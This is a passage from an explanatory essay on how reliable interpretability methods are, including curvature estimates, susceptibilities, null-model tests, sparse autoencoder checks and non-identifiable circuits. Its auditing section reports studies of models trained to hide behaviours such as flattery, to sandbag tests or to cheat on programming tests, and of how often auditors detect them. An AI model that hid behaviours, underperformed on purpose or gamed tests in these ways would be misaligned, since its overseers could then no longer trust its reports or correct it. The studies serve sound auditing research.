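- Output curvature is how steeply the predictions change when the component's whole output is scaled up or down.

If every direction became twice as steep, total curvature would double but the count would rise much less.

At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 components by estimated coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by removal effect (0.80 among the blocks of neurons and 0.51 among the heads). But the inverse temperature was low enough that the estimate ranked components almost exactly as total curvature did (a correlation of 0.997), so this result doesn't show that the theory adds anything to ordinary curvature.

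The agreement also depended on the text and on the units used to measure the weights. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, but that test had only 177 positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The main analysis moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The estimated coefficient therefore depends on the units, although the exact coefficient would not.

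The comparison over training is more informative. The table shows how well changes in each measure from one checkpoint to the next tracked changes in removal effects, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the last two rows, Ji and colleagues also controlled for total curvature. The last column uses the median removal effect across the model instead of the component's own.

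| Measure | Component's own effect | Median effect across the model |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Output curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature tracks a component's own effect barely better than it tracks the model-wide trend. An engineer could use it to notice that the model is reorganising, but not to identify the component responsible. This is partly because a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed 44% of the changes in a component's curvature to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and 21% to the component's own weights.

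The count is more specific to each component, but its correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components mostly growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain. Suppose a component's output is s times its weight, the trained weight is 1, and the loss is ½s²(w − 1)². The coefficient is 1/2 whatever s is, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if s = 1 and by 50 if s = 10.

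The number of directions counted did not level off either. Each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature raised it about fourfold at first, and by more later. The analyst therefore still has to decide how shallow a direction can be and still be included.

Output curvature has by far the best result, but this is less surprising than it looks because scaling a component's output down slightly is a small version of removing it. Ji and colleagues see an advantage in not needing a replacement value, though scaling still moves the output towards zero.

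They also ran the standard sampler on every component, even though it left the region. After they controlled for total curvature, its estimates correlated with the loss's departure from a parabola (0.50). This departure had a slight negative correlation with removal effects (−0.24) and mostly followed a model-wide trend. The standard estimates may therefore track training in general without identifying the components that matter.

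None of the single-component measures handles redundancy well. At training step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the score for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, the heads' combined curvature correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03). A measure of how pairs of components interact correlated only weakly with the extra effect of removing both, at 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for other pairs, on three fresh sets of inputs.

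The study covers one model and one artificial task, so the exact correlations may differ elsewhere.

### From one number to many responses

Even a perfect coefficient wouldn't show what a component computes, because it is only one number. A head that copies names and a head that matches brackets could have the same coefficient. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how each component responds to many different changes in the data, and calls these responses susceptibilities.

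Let φ be the rise in loss when only one component's weights move, and let ΔL be the loss on some other kind of text, such as computer code, minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The formula predicts how the average of φ would change if the data shifted slightly towards code, without retraining the network. If a share h of the data becomes code, the loss changes by hΔL, and weight settings that do well on code become slightly more likely. The average of φ then changes by about −th × Cov(φ, ΔL), and dividing by th gives χ.

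The other kind of text can also be a single token in its context. Suppose that three sampled settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the loss on one token exceeds the overall loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The covariance is about 0.013, so χ is about −0.013. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

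### Finding a circuit from its responses

Baker and colleagues tested this on a 3-million-parameter language model with 16 attention heads in two layers and no blocks of neurons. They calculated every head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer.

The first pattern explained 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. It was nearly the same for all heads and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its values were positive for all five heads in the induction circuit and negative for the other 11. The induction circuit continues repeated text by copying what came next the last time. The eight heads in each layer can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so random splits would match the known circuit in both layers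 about once in 16,000 tries. The second pattern also distinguished the induction circuit in all four models trained from different seeds.

This result doesn't need a hand-picked cut-off, because the sign of each value determines the group. But an analyst who kept only the patterns that explain most of the variation would have discarded the circuit. The third pattern was less clear. It included three heads that earlier experiments had linked to closing brackets, along with others whose role was uncertain.

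In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training by drawing maps that place tokens close together if the heads respond to them similarly. At step 900 the maps showed little separation between kinds of token. Repeated text moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A separate group of spaces and line breaks also appeared, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. The maps looked broadly similar for all four seeds. The mapping method can distort large distances, so the researchers relied only on features they could also check in the original measurements.

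The best evidence that the second pattern reflects a real mechanism comes from changing the training data, which is a much stronger test than finding a circuit that researchers already knew about. In *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

### Hundreds of patterns

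Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M in *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026). They measured the heads' responses to 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar responses, and looked for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 interpretable clusters. The same character often fell into several clusters depending on its use. For example, full stops in decimal numbers were separate from those at the ends of sentences, and asterisks for multiplication were separate from those for formatting.

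Their explanation is that tokens have similar susceptibilities when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the network has learned to respond to those reasons. Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. The tokens in each cluster also stayed close together when Gordon and colleagues measured their susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The agreement between susceptibilities and autoencoders is encouraging because the methods are so different, but the other half of the clusters could be structure that the autoencoders missed, or could depend on choices such as how many neighbours to link.

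These results answer much of the objection about single numbers. A list of the tokens that a head helps to predict is far more informative about its function than a coefficient, although someone still has to read the list and name the pattern. The list may not show how the head makes these predictions, however. A head that helps to predict closing brackets could be tracking every open bracket or just counting them.

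Wang and Murfet show that susceptibilities can sometimes distinguish even these cases. They trained small transformers to classify bracket strings, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, while the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it accepts ")(". Networks that learned different rules differed most in their susceptibilities to strings that almost satisfied one of the rules.

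The theory also predicts which solution training should favour. If two solutions have equal loss and coefficients that differ by 0.5, then with 10,000 examples the simpler one should be about 100 times more likely, ignoring smaller terms. This assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which Wang and Murfet treat as a hypothesis. When they changed the training data to raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution, the share of networks that learned each solution shifted as predicted.

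Susceptibilities are estimated with the same kind of sampling as the coefficient, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. The success with the induction circuit shows that the settings worked in a 3-million-parameter model. Ji and colleagues' failed runs were in a model more than 300 times larger and measured coefficients, not susceptibilities. Recomputing Pythia-1B's susceptibilities using only small weight changes that preserve its predictions would show whether the clusters still appear.

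## When is a stable measurement still wrong?

Real methods are rarely as bad as a tool that always returns the same components, but part of their output can come from the architecture, the input text or the method itself, and that part can be very stable.

Li and Subramani found component circuits that recurred across examples without being specific to a task, and they report two cases where this consistency was misleading. On Boolean logic problems, the same components recurred, but removing them did little more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type. In OLMo-2-1B, circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens of training and less consistent later. The model's accuracy was close to chance for most of its training, so the circuits were probably most consistent when the model could do little better than guess.

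### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper tested BERT, an older language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words without erasing them, and a probe can still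 pick up traces of a word like "terrible". It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to judge reviews.

### Comparing with random networks

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with null models, like the randomly rotated units that Zhou and colleagues used for image classifiers. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
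2. Run the method on the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
4. Rerun the whole method on each null model, including any training the method needs.
5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 null models match or beat the trained network, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of null models. It also means the smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100.

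In the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted whether a review was positive far better than chance. None of these probes did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

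A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

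The choice of null model determines what the test can show. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest isolates what the later layers add, while randomising everything tests the effect of training as a whole. Analysts can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network.

### Significance levels and effect sizes

A significance level of 0.05 is also a cut-off, though it has a stated error rate. Up to 1 in 20 random networks would still pass at that level, so *The Dead Salmons* goes too far in stating that no false findings of this kind can remain if the null models have fully random weights. Testing 12 layers separately raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, an analyst could divide 0.05 by 12, but reaching a p-value that low requires at least 239 null models.

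Reporting an effect size with an interval avoids a pass-or-fail decision. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and averages 74% on random ones. An advantage of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 8.5, shows that training helped and by roughly how much. The 95% level is a convention, but changing it only widens or narrows the interval.

Reporting a difference in standard deviations can also make a small gain look large. In the place-name experiment, the trained final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. If that standard deviation were 0.004, the gain in explained variation would be only 0.1. Publishing the gain itself would prevent this confusion.

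### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these also kept the trained embeddings. Another used the weights from before training. In a separate control, every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between a token and its activations.

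A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements with the AUC.

| Measure | Trained compared with random models |
|---|---|
| AUC of the descriptions | often similar, especially in larger models |
| Variance explained | often similar |
| Cosine between activations and reconstructions | often similar |
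| Spread of each feature over different tokens | higher in trained models, and rising in later layers |

The control's AUC was close to chance, so the descriptions reflected something in the random networks. A likely source is the text itself. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features and is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The features point in new directions, but the same few are active. A feature that responds only to the token "lion" would still do so after the multiplication, and it would be easy to describe. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random nonlinear layers seemed to make their inputs even sparser.

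The last row of the table uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Features of random networks mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. But the control's features had high entropy throughout because they responded to tokens without any pattern. High entropy is therefore evidence of an abstract feature only if the feature also has a description that works.

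Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores can't establish whether autoencoders learn anything meaningful from trained models. Comparing seeds may be more informative, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Reusing the seed would give the same directions for every layer of the same width, in any model, so the average cosine similarity between the dictionaries would be 1 even though training had not shaped their directions.

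In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results on four standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Restricted autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
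| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The milder restriction still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in the study's 2,304-dimensional layer have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so these two measures can detect a fully random dictionary. Concept detection did not distinguish random directions from learned ones. In one comparison, the best single feature scored 0.70 with either. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

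They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features. Several runs could miss the same rare features, and agreement between those runs would not reveal the omission.

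### Several explanations that fit perfectly

Null models can show that an explanation fits no better than chance, but they can't be used to choose between several that fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. A circuit keeps one or both neurons and sets any other to zero, so all three possible circuits reproduce the output exactly.

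| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs, so these inputs can't distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Unlike sampling noise, it doesn't shrink with more data, because the first two columns already cover every possible input. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. As with ACDC, the order of the search can settle the tie. A search that always tried removing A first would return B every time, with a Jaccard index of 1 across samples.

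Forcing one neuron's value distinguishes the candidate circuits, since only the circuit with both neurons matches every column. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would do this.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, including these:

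(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same output. But when both inputs are 1, the two expressions in brackets are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second, so the formulas describe different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. A match required that swapping a step's value between inputs have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

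In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the counts, which suggests that the high counts are partly due to spare capacity.

The counts are for toy networks and can't be applied to language models. But different circuits did the same copying in Pythia, so the problem doesn't disappear with size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found that a loose test can hide the problem. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

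### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Matching an algorithm to a larger network usually requires a learned map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's steps itself, even if the network doesn't perform them.

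The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did. On the recipient task, their nonlinear maps matched an algorithm to randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

Researchers can therefore use random networks to judge maps as well as probes. A map that scores 100% both before and after training provides no evidence about what the network learned. A linear map that scores much higher after training does provide some evidence, but linear maps can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

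### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Researchers had already started comparing circuits with random alternatives. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole network each score higher on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the whole network's scores.
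- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit is as dispensable as connections added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by design | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient task | fail | fail | fail |
| Later-year task | fail | fail | fail |

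The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the network scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that did much better than the network on half of the prompts and much worse on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this for its transfer test, which had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

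A more lenient test compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 0.05 level, that it beats more than 90% of such circuits. The recipient and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. But removing about 20% of the recipient circuit and 50% of the later-year circuit had little effect on faithfulness, so a circuit can be far better than random and still include many unnecessary parts.

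Later work has built on these tests. *The Dead Salmons* calls them the closest precedent for its own proposal. Li and Subramani use a related measure that gives an effect size, which they report with 95% intervals:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 without the random components and to 0.35 without the circuit, necessity is (0.80 − 0.35)/0.90, or 0.5. Most of the component circuits tested had clearly positive necessity, even though many were no more important to their own task than other tasks' circuits were. Comparing a circuit with random components is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is specific to one task.

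### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations can coexist if each is useful for prediction or control. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons* also judges explanations by their usefulness for a stated purpose, but warns that a test of usefulness needs null models too.

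The reply is convincing when the circuit is used to predict the output, because any of the three circuits in the two-neuron example does this correctly on every ordinary input. The reply is weaker when the circuit is used to control the network. An engineer who found the circuit with B and deleted B to stop the behaviour would fail, because A would still produce it.

So researchers have to decide which questions an explanation should answer before they can say whether several explanations are equally good. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. If several remain, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. Reporting that either A or B is enough is more useful to the engineer than a perfectly stable report of B, because it shows that stopping the behaviour requires removing both.

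## What do auditors and engineers gain?

Auditors mostly compare two models or two versions of the same model. They need measurements that don't depend on which analyst takes them and that differ when the models differ. If an analyst's settings can reverse the comparison, the auditor may approve the worse model.

### Comparing image generators

Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025) compared eight image generators in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*. They trained 250 sparse dictionaries on images and captions, had an AI model describe what each feature responded to, and kept 5,309 features with reliable descriptions. Human raters agreed with these descriptions 93% of the time. Some features respond to errors, such as hands with extra fingers. To score a generator for physical errors, they counted the error features with activations above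 a cut-off τ in each image and averaged the counts, so a lower score is better.

Raising τ lowered the scores and made the descriptions more accurate. According to Tang and colleagues, it also separated the generators more clearly. An auditor could therefore report a large or a small difference between the same two generators, depending on τ.

The choice of cut-off can also change which generator looks better. Suppose each image from generator A activates ten error features at a strength of 5, and each image from generator B activates three at a strength of 12. With τ = 4, A scores 10 and B scores 3, so B looks better. With τ = 9, A scores 0 and B still scores 3, so A looks better. Adding up the scores over every cut-off gives the total activation, which is 50 for A and 36 for B. The total doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it counts ten weak signs of an error as worse than three strong ones.

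The study's examples use different cut-offs (τ). For human figures, τ is 9 in a picture from the generator Kolors, where three features are active, and 7 in a picture from DALL·E 3, where seven are active. Part of the difference in the number of active features could come from the cut-off.

### Looking for planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so researchers test auditing tools by training models to have a known flaw and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

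In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, and raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from a middle layer, helped little. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

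Autoencoders helped in one case. The agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. But two of the tools that only prompt the model each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating.

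These results could reflect a weak investigator, since the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models from three companies and studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Each predictor read a conversation and judged whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to autoencoder features, or to either of two tools that describe activations in words, did not improve the predictions. One likely reason is that the tools mostly described the relevant topic and the behaviour without linking them. One tool's descriptions explicitly gave a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

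*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based importance scores raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

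Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked whether a fact affected the decision, while the other tools mostly tracked which fact it was and what value it had. Tools that track only a fact's identity and value could give very similar results for every model without revealing any model's rule.

### False alarms in an audit

An auditor also has to avoid flagging harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

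After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming. Probes on the activations gave better evidence than reading transcripts, but the probes also responded to the harmless quirks, and the team found them hard to calibrate. Training each model on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability every time, but it also improved some of the harmless models. The auditors ended with two correct classifications.

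### The same flaw in another model

Companies update their models often, so an auditor needs to know whether a tool that found a flaw in one version would find it in the next. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it would. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in models, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often. The success of four tools that examine a model's internals still varied widely with the training method. When new models learned the behaviour from the first models' outputs, the tools usually did much worse.

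Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that how much internal tools help an auditor also depends on the type of flaw. They audited 163 medical models, each trained to have one of three biases. All three internal tools helped the auditor find a bias towards lower doses for Asian patients. But honesty steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale when the bias was towards aggressive treatment of young patients.

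If an internal tool finds no flaws in a model, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, unless the tool has recently found similar flaws in similar models. Auditors could test the tool by planting flaws in each new version of the model, using several training methods. How to make internal tools clearly useful to auditing agents is still an open problem, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Debugging

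An engineer who finds a fault usually changes the model next. If the finding does not hold across data samples and seeds, the repair may fail or break something else. The agreement circuit, for example, worked on one sentence and reversed the answer on another. Certified Circuits protects against small changes to the dataset but not against the choice of scoring method.

One advantage of debugging over auditing is that a successful repair helps to confirm the diagnosis. For example, the measurement of attention outputs led to a repair that left far fewer dead autoencoder features, although it fixed a research tool, not a fault in a model's behaviour.

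Engineers can often find a misleading cue without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a programming function, randomNum(max, min), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled it: after an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation like this costs one or two dollars, so an internal measurement is useful only if it is cheaper or reveals something that changing the prompt would miss.

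### Using circuits to change a model

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and uses them to modify models. They tested whether circuit scores helped with three engineering jobs.

Engineers prune a model by deleting its least important parts to make it smaller. The researchers pruned 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on yes-or-no questions. Before pruning, its accuracy was 75.5% and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 11.

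| How the parts were ranked | Accuracy after pruning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss) | 78% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 74% | 156 |
| EAP | 65% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 43% | 36 |
| At random | 39% | about 340,000 |
| Size of the weights | 38% | 3,335 |

Pruning with EAP-IG, which had done very well at finding faithful circuits, left a model that scored below chance on these questions, although it preserved ordinary text prediction best. Across ten ranking methods, those that found more faithful circuits under patching tended to prune worse (a correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed.

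Stability didn't guarantee a useful ranking either. In six other models, EAP-IG circuits from different data samples had an average Jaccard index between 0.80 and 0.92. These circuits kept about 70% of the components, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.54.

The second job was quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. The engineer has to choose which parts to keep at full precision. Faithfulness with everything outside the circuit set to zero predicted how much accuracy the model would keep (a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods), but faithfulness under patching did not. Seth and colleagues suggest that zeroing resembles the damage from quantisation more closely than patching does. An engineer should therefore choose a test that resembles the planned change.

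The third job was fine-tuning only the circuit, the 30% of the model that mattered most for a task. Across 16 comparisons, this was on average no more accurate than fine-tuning a random 30%. Both methods protected the model's general ability to predict text. Without the random baseline, the researchers could have credited the circuit with a benefit that came from leaving 70% of the model unchanged.

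They also found a circuit in a small Qwen model that recovered 85% of its refusal of harmful requests under patching. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones. An engineer who kept only this circuit to preserve refusals would have made the model less safe.

Engineers can also rewrite a mechanism directly, as in the emoticon edit made with VPD, but that edit had side effects, so they should test unrelated behaviour too.

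### From a score to a decision

Auditors and engineers still need a cut-off when they decide whether to release a model or investigate a warning. They can set it by comparing the harm from missing a real problem with the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a warning has probability p of being real. Taking the harm from one false alarm as the unit, the expected harm is 50p if the auditor ignores the warning and 1 − p if the auditor acts on it. The auditor should therefore act when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

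This works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. For example, about 2% of the warnings scored at 2% should turn out to be real. Someone first has to check the scores against cases with known answers.

Choosing the cut-off to minimize expected loss also limits the harm from small instabilities. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the true probability is 2.5%, but a new seed lowers the estimate to 1.5%, so the auditor ignores the warning. The expected loss rises from 0.975 to 1.25 false alarms. If the true probability were 50%, ignoring the warning would raise it from 0.5 to 25. Stability therefore matters most when an error could move a score far across the cut-off.

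AUC doesn't measure how well a detector performs at the cut-off people will use. Suppose detector A ranks 60% of harmful conversations above all the harmless ones and the rest at random, while detector B ranks every harmful conversation just below the top 20% of harmless ones. Both have an AUC of 0.80. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 60% of harmful conversations and B catches none.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too high. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, that rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. At the 50-to-1 ratio, catching 60 of the 100 harmful conversations is worth 3,000 false alarms, so a detector with that catch rate needs a false-alarm rate below 0.3% to be worth using.

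Accuracy can hide the same problem. Tang and colleagues tested their error features on 3,410 images, 2,522 of which contained physical errors. The features were 76.6% accurate, compared with 72.3% for GPT-4o and between 28% and 35% for five other models. But a system that reported an error in every image would have scored 74.0%, and one that never reported an error would have scored 26.0%. The ranking may mostly reflect how readily each system reports an error. Comparing the systems' catch rates at the same false-alarm rate would show whether it does.

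### Explaining a decision to the person affected

People who are refused a loan want to know why, and they may change their behaviour or appeal based on the answer. If the explanation depends on which analyst wrote it, they may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. In Mahale's circuit experiment, changing the settings usually changed the explanation.

Even a simple model can have two correct explanations. Suppose a lender gives one point per $1,000 of income and three points per year of credit history, and requires 60 points. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and four years of history has 42 points.

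| Compared with | Average income | Average history | Points lost on income | Points lost on history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | $40,000 | 5 years | 10 | 3 |
| applicants who barely passed | $33,000 | 9 years | 3 | 15 |

The main reason for refusal is low income in the first row and short history in the second. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary accepts the baseline used in either row. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, which is a cut-off on the length of the explanation.

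EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. The applicant above, for example, could be told that six more years of history would have been enough. Anyone with access to the system can check that statement by running it again with the longer history, without choosing a baseline.

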